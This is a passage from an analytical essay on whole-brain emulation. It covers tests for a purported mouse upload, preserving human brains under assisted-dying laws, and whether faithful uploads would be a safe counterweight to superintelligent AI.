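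Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the field could stagnate without shared benchmarks. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations on ten biological features. It finds that the simulations generally model connectivity well, but that their makers have done little to check simulated behaviour against real animals.

### Six tests and how to fool them

The table runs from the weakest test to the strongest.

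| Test | What to ask for | How an emulation could pass falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible behaviour on video | A virtual mouse that explores, grooms and eats | Ready-made controllers in the body do the work |
| Measured behaviour | Speeds, pauses and choices within the range of real mice | Developers tuned the body to match those measurements |
| Neural activity | A match with recordings that nobody used to build the model | Only the averages match, or a network without mouse wiring matches equally well |
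| Damage and drugs | The right abilities fail and the others survive | Developers put in the known effect by hand, or any damage of that size would have done the same |
| New situations | The same choices and mistakes as real mice | The situation allows only one sensible action |
| An individual memory | Something that only the scanned mouse had learned | The answer leaked in through the virtual world or the developers |

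Some measurements of behaviour depend more on the body than on the brain. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the connectomes of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies and swapped the virtual muscles for various motors. With the same female connectome and walking controller, the fly walked at 11.1 millimetres a second with a simple motor and 4.6 with more realistic muscles. A developer could therefore match a real fly's speed without changing the emulated brain. The legs' resistance to being pushed was a better test of the wiring, since it persisted after 39 of 40 changes to the muscles or motors.

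Comparing neural activity takes several measurements. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) suggests checking how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, how closely they fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. But a model can match some real activity just by doing the same task. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind trained an artificial network to move a virtual rat the way real rats move. The network's activity predicted activity in rats' motor areas better than the rats' own movements did, although the network was not modeled on a rat brain's wiring.

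Each neuron in a mouse emulation should behave like its counterpart in the scanned mouse, and the emulation should match that mouse better than it matches other mice. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because two recordings of the same mouse on different days would also differ. The Carboncopies Foundation wants the comparison to include times when the animal isn't performing a task, since a task can force very different brains into similar activity.

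Damage tests need a comparison with random damage. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly no longer found food after they removed its mushroom body, though it still walked and avoided walls. When they instead removed the same number of neurons at random, it reached an average of 2.55 of three odour sources. A similar test exists for mice. Damage to the hippocampus leaves a mouse able to swim to a platform it can see, but makes it much worse at finding one hidden just under the water. The same damage should have the same effect on an emulated mouse.

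Drugs are harder to simulate because the model has to include the molecules they act on. Diazepam, a sedative, strengthens inhibitory synapses that have certain receptors. If developers strengthen every inhibitory synapse and the virtual mouse slows down, they have shown very little. A more convincing test would use the receptors visible in the scanned brain to predict an effect that developers had not tuned the model to produce.

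New situations are a good test of whether developers have fitted a model too closely to familiar ones. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* that an upload should respond to new situations as the original animal would have. The Beat Saber fly, trained on a single song, would fail this test. For a mouse, researchers could block a familiar route and compare the emulation's detours with those of live mice. The emulation should also make the same mistakes as the original. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia, so performing better than the original is evidence that the emulation is inaccurate.

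### Shuffled brains and simple scripts

All these tests mean more if the virtual mouse fails them when researchers replace its brain with something else. The simplest replacement is a script. In Minnick and colleagues' arenas, the fly with real wiring reached about 30 of the 32 odour sources. A script that walked straight to the nearest source reached 29 if walls stopped it, and all 32 if it could slide along them. The script had an unfair advantage because it knew where the sources were, but someone who saw only the scores could not have told which one had a brain.

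Another replacement is the brain of a different animal. Two weeks after Eon announced its fly, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a "digital sphinx", a worm's connectome in a fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. The team trained software to turn the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the body walked like a fly. If Eon trains any part of a mouse emulation, it should repeat the training with another animal's brain.

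Shuffling is the most informative control, because researchers can choose what to scramble. Muñoz Arias did this for the response of MN9, the fly's feeding neuron, to sugar:

| What the shuffle changes | What it keeps | MN9's response to sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Targets anywhere in the nervous system | Each connection's source and number of synapses | None |
| Targets within a broad class of neurons | The above, and which classes connect | None |
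| Targets within a cell type | The above, and which types connect | About normal or higher |
| Numbers of synapses among a neuron's connections | Exactly which neurons connect | None, or almost none |

Feeding depends on which types of neuron are connected, but not on which individual neurons of each type are connected. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model works like a fly, but not of whether it works like one particular fly. The most important control for a mouse upload is to shuffle which individual neurons are connected while preserving the connections between types. This would probably destroy much of what the mouse had learned but leave its typical mouse wiring largely in place. If the shuffled emulation passes a test as easily as the original emulation, the test cannot show that anyone has uploaded an individual.

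A connectome can look better than it is when compared with shuffled networks that preserve too few of its properties. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) found that a connectome's apparent advantage disappeared once each neuron in the random networks had as many connections as in the connectome. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) similarly found that, in a fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determined the overall response, while the exact wiring determined where inputs went.

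A strong-looking shuffle can also add something useful by accident. Park's randomised foragers gained shortcuts from smell to movement and, on average, outperformed the real connectome. Their lead almost vanished when Park kept all the connections out of the senses and into the movement neurons, and shuffled only those in between.

Training makes the comparison even less clear. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, a trained fly with rewired connections was 13.6 degrees off course on the sharpest turns, compared with 8.3 degrees for one with the real wiring. But the rewired fly could still walk, so a video of either would have looked like success.

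Researchers also need enough shuffled copies. With only five, the real network will have the highest or lowest score by chance one time in three. It takes 39 to bring that down to one in 20. The extra runs require only computing time, so a company that can run one emulated mouse has little excuse for skipping them.

Tests should also include trials where the correct response is to do nothing. Muñoz Arias's model of a male fly signalled take-off every time an object loomed towards it, but so did all the copies with shuffled synapse counts. Some of those copies also signalled take-off when there was no threat.

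### What a mouse needs besides a brain

The fly demonstration used an existing virtual body that could already walk and groom. Several virtual rodent bodies also exist, but they solve only part of Eon's problem. In 2021, a team that included researchers at EPFL, where NeuroMechFly was built, published a model of a mouse's whole skeleton with muscles in all four limbs, but no nervous system to move them. The virtual rat from Harvard and Google DeepMind moves realistically, but a trained network controls it. If Eon used a similar controller for its mouse, it would face the same objection as it did with the fly.

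A real mouse coordinates its legs with circuits in its spinal cord, which a brain scan would miss. Modellers have simulated these circuits well enough to reproduce a mouse's change from walking to trotting and galloping as it speeds up. But they modelled groups of neurons and chose the connection strengths themselves, without using a connectome. Andregg's plan to scan the body along with the brain could supply the real wiring, but would require imaging much more tissue.

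Even complete wiring for the brain and nerve cord may not be enough. Muñoz Arias had it for two flies, yet neither emulation could hold itself upright or walk on six legs without an engineered controller.

A brain emulation would also lack the mouse's retinas, inner ears and whisker roots, which lie outside the brain. Developers would have to work out what signals these organs send, and a mistake could make a good brain model perform badly. Neither of Muñoz Arias's flies turned towards an odour 15 millimetres away, because the concentration at its two antennae differed by less than 1 per cent.

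An emulated mouse would also need a reason to act. Researchers usually get mice to run mazes by keeping them slightly hungry, but the hormones that signal hunger come largely from the gut and fat, not the brain. Developers could imitate hunger by activating the emulation's AgRP neurons, cells deep in the brain that make even well-fed mice eat when active. This would be a reasonable shortcut if they disclosed it.

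Muñoz Arias set a good example for such disclosures by labelling every engineered stand-in, making it possible to switch each one off, and listing about 150 assumptions. Anyone judging an announcement of a mouse brain emulation should ask for a similar list and for the results with each stand-in turned off.

### When a model counts as an upload

Andregg believes that uploading comes in levels, and told The Verge in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* that nobody yet knows how much biology an upload has to capture. Zeleznikow-Johnston objects that "partial upload" could describe many existing brain models, and thinks that calling something an "upload" is a claim about identity. When someone uploads a photo, the file is the photo, and nobody would call a rough sketch of it a partial upload.

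Philosophers who spoke to The Verge were also divided. Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, said he would never use the term "uploaded animal", because the aim is to emulate only the animal's brain. Tom McClelland, of Cambridge, said Eon might at best have uploaded some of the fly's mind.

The Carboncopies Foundation sets a stricter test, based on what happens inside the model. A brain emulation has to reproduce the animal's own patterns of activity, even if that makes it slower at a task such as running a maze, whereas an AI system only has to run the maze efficiently. For a fly, the foundation would check whether the internal compass behaves like a real fly's, whether responses change with the animal's state, and whether the model carries an individual's memories, and it describes a model that fails as a "generic model, not an upload".

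Andregg is right that emulations can be better or worse, but his levels are not much use until he says what each requires. He describes a successful high-fidelity upload as including a person's values, memories and relationships. By that standard, an uploaded mouse should at least remember something the original learned.

Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. It expected to share the framework in the "medium-term future" and ask others for comments. It does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

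Other people have proposed standards, though none is ready to use:

- The 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute separates an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species from one that matches a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider its criteria underdeveloped.
- Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a set of benchmarks that would combine predicting neural activity, behaving in a virtual body, and responding correctly when researchers switch neurons on or off.
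- Linssen and Koene, who both work at Carboncopies, define fidelity as how closely an emulation's scores match the original's across many tests of brain activity, skills and personal memories. They consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient.
- Carboncopies is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to work out how to validate emulations.

A company should set the pass marks before it runs the tests, whichever standard it uses, because otherwise it could easily choose a threshold that turns a near miss into a pass. Minnick and colleagues set theirs in advance, and when one steering neuron missed its mark by 0.004 spikes a second, they reported a miss.

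### A mouse that knows five mazes

Suppose researchers train a mouse in five mazes, each with eight arms and its own wall patterns. In each maze, they choose one arm at random and always put food at the end of it. They keep their choices secret from everyone who will build the emulation. Once the mouse reliably goes to the right arm first, they check that it recognises virtual copies of the mazes by having it run through them on a ball, with no food or odour to guide it.

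They then preserve and scan the brain, and the developers build the emulation. Somebody outside the company puts the emulation in the same virtual mazes, again without food, and records which arm it chooses first.

One maze would not be enough. An emulation with a built-in habit of going to the third arm would be right one time in eight, and restarting it a hundred times would only repeat the same lucky answer. With five mazes, an emulation with no knowledge of the mazes would get all five right one time in 32,768 (8⁵), at least four right about one time in 910, and at least three right about one time in 62. Using several mazes would also let researchers get a clear result from one mouse, which matters when a single scan may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

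The researchers would run the same test on copies of the emulation with connections shuffled within each cell type.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Four or five right, with shuffled copies no better than chance | Strong evidence that the emulation kept the mouse's memories |
| Four or five right, with shuffled copies just as good | The answers probably came from the virtual mazes or the developers |
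| Normal exploring, but choices no better than chance | Possibly a good generic mouse, but not an upload of this one |
| Chance at first, then improvement when food is added | The emulation can learn, but does not remember |
| No walking, or no reaction to the mazes | No evidence either way about memory |

If the virtual body fails, the researchers could still look for the memory inside the emulated brain. Some neurons in a mouse's hippocampus fire only when the mouse is in a particular place. The researchers could record these neurons during training, find the same ones in the scan, and give the emulation the visual input from each maze. If the neurons fired in the same places as during training, and did not do so in the shuffled copies, that would be good evidence that the emulation had kept a map of the maze, but not that it remembered where the food was.

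A failure could also come from errors in the connectome. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that changing how this small circuit is reconstructed can alter the map about as much as choosing a different fly. In pilot tests on 16 trained models of the circuit, changing the connection strengths by just 1 per cent in the most damaging way raised the typical error in the fly's sense of direction from 3 degrees to 21. Before researchers test an emulated mouse's memory in a maze, two teams could separately trace the same piece of the original mouse's brain. If their maps differed as much as maps of two different mice, they would be too inaccurate for the maze test to be worth running.

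## From an emulated mouse to an uploaded person

If a slice tears or a stain misses a protein, a team emulating a mouse can learn from the failure and prepare another mouse. But a person has only one brain, and the scan destroys it. The standard of success is also higher. A mouse emulation that explored, ate and learned like a typical mouse would be a major success, but a donor who hoped to survive would need an emulation of themselves in particular, rather than one that merely behaved like a typical human.

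Researchers will also have less to work with for humans than for mice. They can record a mouse's neurons and then kill it at the best moment for the tissue. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes Zanichelli and colleagues, who write that recordings of single neurons will probably never be available for human brain models, for physical and ethical reasons.

Brain preservation is the part of Eon's plan for humans that is closest to ready, but nobody appears to have preserved a whole human brain well enough to trace its neurons. Eon's claim that uploads would be a safe form of superintelligence is much weaker, mainly because the AI that uploads are meant to keep up with will probably arrive first.

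### Preserving a human brain

Eon is connected to this work through its chief scientific officer, Aurelia Song, who also leads Nectome. In 2015 she combined two preservation methods. Aldehydes such as formaldehyde fix a brain's structure almost at once but do not keep it intact for a century. Antifreeze chemicals let a brain cool into a glassy solid that can last indefinitely, but they draw out water and crush the tissue as they enter. Song fixed the brain first, then added the antifreeze slowly.

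The Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth founded, had offered a prize for preserving the connectome of a large mammal's whole brain, as its *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* states. Song describes the judging in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days, then imaged randomly chosen samples himself. He and Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images and agreed that she had won. This is good evidence that the wiring survived, although nobody could image the whole brain to confirm it.

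That method has to start while the animal is alive and unconscious. Song spent nine years adapting it to start after the heart stops. The new version needs a blood thinner before death, and work on the body has to begin within 12 minutes, or about 14 according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026). The longest delays in the table come from doctors at a German university hospital (Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, in German). "Traceable" means someone could follow each synapse back to its neurons.

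| Brain | Delay after death | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit and pig, for the prizes | None | Traceable | Song |
| Pig, newer method | Surgery took 4.5 minutes | Appears traceable | Song |
| Rat, in front of an outside evaluator | 5 minutes | Traceable | Song |
| Pigs | About 18 minutes | Cells breaking down | Hoodline |
| Man of 46 with ALS, a fatal nerve disease | About 90 minutes | Not traceable | Song |
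| Woman in her early fifties with ALS | 20 hours | Some synapses visible, tissue full of small holes | German and colleagues |
| Two other patients | More than 24 hours | Decay visible to the naked eye | German and colleagues |

The brain from the 90-minute case is the best-preserved whole human brain Song has seen, but Hayworth did not think anyone could trace it, and the chemicals never reached some regions. A carefully planned human case might go as well as the pig's. But if a dying person's oxygen falls slowly, damage could start before the 12 minutes begin.

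Traceable wiring may not be enough to recover a person's memories. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) asked 334 US physicians to imagine a preserved brain with its synapses and key molecules intact. The median physician gave a 25.5 per cent chance that it still held enough memory and personality to make future revival possible. In the team's earlier survey, the median neuroscientist's estimate for a brain preserved under ideal conditions was 40 per cent.

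These are educated guesses, and Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation. The guesses also leave out every later step, so the chance of a successful upload must be lower.

Cold storage could at least preserve the brain of someone who died in 2030 until scanning a human brain became practical, perhaps in the 2040s. Eon would first have to show that a brain stored in antifreeze still swells and stains evenly for expansion microscopy, because Hayworth and Seung judged Song's samples with electron microscopes instead.

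### Why preservation has to wait for death

Starting preservation before the heart stops would give the best tissue. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know of nowhere this is legal, even for someone who has chosen an assisted death, because a court might treat it as illegally hastening death. Nectome once proposed connecting terminally ill customers to life support, anaesthetising them and pumping preservative into their arteries while they were still alive. MIT ended a contract with Nectome in 2018, according to Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018).

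Nectome now works within assisted-dying laws, which exist in at least ten US states and the District of Columbia, according to Death with Dignity's *State Statute Navigator* (2026). The patient must swallow the drug, and preservation can begin only after a declaration of death. In May 2026, Hoodline reported that the company intended to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months. The Hospitalist reported that Oregon dropped its residency requirement in 2023, so volunteers could come from other states. They would have to donate their bodies and brains to research, so anyone hoping to wake up would depend on the researchers' goodwill.

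Legal assisted dying does not guarantee well-preserved brain tissue. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that competent adults may end their lives with other people's help, whether or not they are ill, but the police and a prosecutor must clear every unnatural death. The woman with ALS had consented to brain preservation and told her doctors which week she planned to die. She died at home, and the hospital could not remove her brain until the next morning.

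German and colleagues propose a dedicated hospital unit where patients would die under legal supervision. Staff would wait briefly to rule out a spontaneous recovery, then start work in an operating theatre. If the wait lasted only a few minutes, staff could start after death and still be within Song's limit. This also seems more achievable than changing the law to allow an earlier start, because most places that permit organ donation after the heart stops already use a short wait. *Structural brain preservation* points out that transplant teams have solved similar problems with coroners.

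In the physician survey, 44.3 per cent thought it should be legal to start earlier, once a patient who has taken the lethal drug is unconscious, and 28.8 per cent thought it should not.

The German ruling may also not cover patients who choose preservation, because it protects a decision to end one's life and they hope not to end theirs. German and colleagues argue that the right should still apply. If the law lets people die and have their brains destroyed, it is hard to see why it should forbid the same death with the brain kept intact.

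### What a donor would be agreeing to

The woman with ALS chose preservation six months before she told her doctors that she wanted an assisted death. She had been told that future technology might read out memories or restore brain function, but that nobody could foresee the consequences. That was honest, but it is a weak basis for consenting to be uploaded.

German and colleagues suggest that an assisted death should have formal approval before anyone seeks consent for organ donation, so that patients don't die early to donate. This safeguard would work less well for uploading, because preservation may be the patient's reason for dying now. A person with dementia loses memories by waiting, so they have a reason to die while still fairly well. A company selling uploads would profit from that decision, so neither Eon nor Nectome should have any part in approving it.

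On its undated draft home page, Eon Systems offers the first human uploads to "terminal patients and early adopters". US assisted-dying laws cover only the terminally ill, so healthy early adopters would have to wait.

The agreement would also have to settle what happens after the scan, including how many copies to run, who owns the files, who may edit the copies and when someone may switch them off. Catherine Liang, one of six researchers the McGovern Institute interviewed, raises consent, ownership and the legal rights of digital minds as unresolved problems. A donor can leave instructions, but the upload might wake up and disagree with them. Since the upload would have to live with the result, its wishes should probably override the donor's, including a wish to be switched off.

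### Eon's argument that uploads would be safe

Andregg presents uploading as an alternative to a future in which a few laboratories build opaque AI and everyone else hopes it shares their values. He does not set the argument out in steps, but it needs all of these to be true:

1. Superintelligent AI is coming.
2. A faithful upload keeps the original person's values.
3. Those values make the upload safe, even when it is very powerful.
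4. People can speed up and edit the upload so that it keeps pace with AI, without spoiling its values.
5. Uploads arrive in time to make a difference.

People in this debate disagree about whether anyone can delay superintelligence, though few dispute that it is possible. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the essay's author argues that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who takes the other side, thinks the world is very unlikely to adopt them. The timing is awkward for Eon because if superintelligence comes sooner, people might want uploads more, to balance it, but would be less likely to have them.

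### Whether a person's values would survive and be safe

The draft home page describes a digital human as "aligned by definition". But if "digital human" means an emulation that has kept a human's values, Eon still has to show that it has made one.

Early human emulations probably would not qualify as uploaded people. Modellers will lack many measurements, and the obvious remedy is to train the model until it performs well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this makes the emulation more capable but no more human, because it is much easier to find an algorithm that works than to find the one the brain uses. The paper describes a hypothetical emulation that passes for human over 30 seconds, then drifts away from human behaviour as its inhuman learning rules take effect. A conversation with a new upload would not reveal that later drift.

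Supporters of emulation reply that the brain processes information at a higher level than single molecules, so a model can leave out a great deal without changing the person. The essay accepts part of this. But a model that gets perception and speech right could still get slow changes in mood or attachment wrong, and those changes strongly affect how someone treats other people.

Even a perfect upload could be dangerous. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, objects that uploads are not aligned with humanity because humans are not aligned with one another. A faithful upload of a cruel person would be cruel. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the concern that even a decent person might behave worse with abilities and surroundings that no human has ever had. An upload that could copy itself and think faster than its opponents would have more power than most dictators,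 and people who acquire great power are not reliably safe.

One response is to choose carefully whom to upload. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that the first person uploaded will set the tone for everything that follows. The literature review cites a suggestion to emulate particularly moral people. Eon's draft would instead select people who are dying or can afford the price, and neither criterion assesses character.

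A better response is that uploads only have to be safer than other AI. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Bostrom has argued that people would understand emulations better than other AI because they have long experience of reasoning about human minds. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that a true human emulation would be mostly aligned, and that its risks would probably be worth taking given the danger from AI. This is a good argument for preferring a faithful upload to an AI whose goals nobody understands, but not for giving any one upload unchecked power.

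### Speeding up, editing and copying

Making an upload faster is the least intrusive change, because it leaves the mind's structure alone. At 20 times normal speed, a researcher could do ten years of work in six months. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion that included Sandberg, considers a proposal to upload AI safety researchers to gain this kind of speed. The uploads would only need to do their jobs, not rule anyone. But they would still live through those ten years, during which people outside the computer would seem very slow to them, and people's values can change a lot in a decade.

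Editing an upload is riskier. Andregg lists "editable" among the attractions of an upload, but an edit that made someone better at planning could also make them more ruthless. Developers would have to check whether a mind smarter than their own still had the intended values, which is the same problem they face with AI. It would help to make small changes, compare each version with an unedited copy, and revert if something went wrong, but this would be slow, and a competitor that skipped the checks would progress faster.

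Copying emulations can change the mix of values in a population even if no individual's values change. Robin Hanson, one of Eon's advisers, explored this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by emulations. When workers can be copied cheaply, employers make many copies of the most productive people and few of anyone else, and wages fall towards the cost of running the computers. Each emulation might be faithful to its original, but most would be copies of the people most willing to work on those terms. Hanson finds much to like in such a world, but it is very different from the one Andregg hopes for, in which ordinary people use uploading to take part in the future.

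### Partial brain models and the race with AI

Research towards uploads could also speed up the AI that Andregg worries about. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that scientists will understand parts of the brain long before they can emulate all of it. If those parts include whatever makes humans good at learning and reasoning, AI companies can use them immediately, without copying anybody's values. On this view, solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range. Bostrom similarly warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that work on emulation might produce AI loosely based on the brain before it produced a faithful copy.

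Byrnes replies that it depends on which parts of the brain people study. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which thousands of small studies already examine, so a big map would reveal little that is new and dangerous. Human drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all would take centuries at that rate. A connectome could show researchers which groups to study first and help people design AI with kinder motives.

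This is a good defence of mapping brains, but a weaker one of Eon. Byrnes agrees with the essay about projects that aim for a true human emulation. Andregg also lists discovering "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" as one of three benefits of emulation, which is the danger the essay describes. The risk is probably smaller than it once was, since AI companies have come so far without copying the brain. Eon could reduce it further by saying which findings it would keep secret.

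The timing is harder to defend. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI surpasses the best humans at virtually every mental task around the end of 2027, about when Eon hopes to finish its mouse emulation. Even if the scenario is ten years too early, such AI would still come before the first human emulation on Schons's forecast. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, also concludes that human emulations, if anyone ever makes them, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence.

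Advanced AI could then make emulation much faster, perhaps within a year or two. But people would already be living with the AI, and would have to trust it to build the uploads meant to keep them safe.

A long pause in AI development would make Eon's argument more plausible. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which AI catastrophes in the 2030s lead to a pause and researchers later turn to emulation as a more promising route. Without a pause, uploading seems more likely to follow superintelligence than to help people prepare for it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that a workshop rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety, but also its least feasible.

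### Whether the upload is the person or a copy

Suppose a company scans a donor called Ruth and runs two uploads from the same file. Both remember her childhood and signing the consent form, and expect to go home to her husband. Within an hour they have had different conversations, and one could be switched off while the other carried on. They are two people, so they cannot both be Ruth.

It is more natural to say that both uploads are copies than that only the one started first is Ruth, since it would be strange for her survival to depend on the order in which an engineer started them. If both are copies, a single upload is a copy too, because making a second one does nothing to the first. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from cases like this. He argued that Ruth should care whether someone continues her memories and character, even if two people do, rather than whether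 anyone is the same person as her.

Andregg says that a successful upload "should feel like you". Both of Ruth's uploads would pass that test, so passing it does not show that either is her. Liang calls the risk catastrophic if uploading only makes a copy while the original dies. For a healthy person, this is a strong reason not to upload early. For somebody about to die anyway, a copy that remembers their life and loves their family may be worth having even if it is not a way to survive.

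Birch's objection that Eon's method leaves out the rest of the animal applies to people too. Caitlin Lienkaemper of the McGovern Institute says that she is her body as much as her thoughts, and that she values her connection to the natural world. A realistic virtual body might partly answer her first point, but not her second.

### Consciousness and the welfare of emulations

Wright reports that Eon believes a perfect emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Friston says that inferring experience from a simulation of a conscious system is a category error. The neuroscientist Anil Seth compares this inference to expecting a computer that simulates a rainstorm to get wet. The comparison is fair if consciousness depends on living tissue, because an emulation then could not be conscious. But if consciousness is a kind of information processing, an emulation could have it, just as a simulated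 calculator really does add.

The McGovern Institute's researchers are divided as well. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Alan Jasanoff says even a full map of the brain would not easily explain why people feel anything. Lienkaemper points out that scientists do not agree on how to measure consciousness, and that a measure that worked on people might fail on machines. So a company could sell uploads for years without anyone knowing whether they feel anything. Whether they do matters a great deal to customers who want to survive, but less to the safety argument, because an upload that behaved exactly like a kind person would be just as safe if it felt nothing.

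Andregg applies this uncertainty to the fly, writing that nobody knows what its experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give it a rich environment, "not just a test box". *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that he later said the fly is conscious in a limited sense because it can smell, see and taste. This is weak evidence, since a smoke alarm also responds to smells and Eon itself calls the fly's vision somewhat decorative. But his principle that people who build such beings must care for them is a good one, and it would matter much more for a mouse.

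Most people accept that mice feel pain. The more faithful a mouse emulation is, the harder it becomes to claim that it feels nothing, so if Eon succeeded, its mouse might be able to suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed assuming, as a precaution, that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. Under this rule, Eon would need a good reason for every painful experiment and limits on how long each one ran. It could also do things that are impossible with a living mouse, such as blocking pain signals without side effects or saving the animal's state instead of killing it.

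Some of the most useful tests would conflict with these duties. Researchers would want to run dozens of copies with scrambled connections, and nobody knows what that would be like for the mouse. A badly tuned emulation might have seizures or feel constant fear while its virtual body sat still. Eon could watch for activity like that seen in distressed living mice and stop the run when it appeared. Animal research rules are written for living animals, so an outside committee would probably have to volunteer to review the work.

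With a human emulation, the same experiments would be much harder to justify. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* imagines a company that tunes its emulations by trial and error and tests their safety in a high-security laboratory. Safety regulators might reasonably demand this, but if the emulation is a person, the company would be imprisoning and experimenting on someone who may not have agreed to it. Practising on mice would prevent some errors, but developers would still have to make the last adjustments, to language and personal memory, on an emulated human. Each failed attempt could produce a person who remembers signing the consent form and is confused or frightened.
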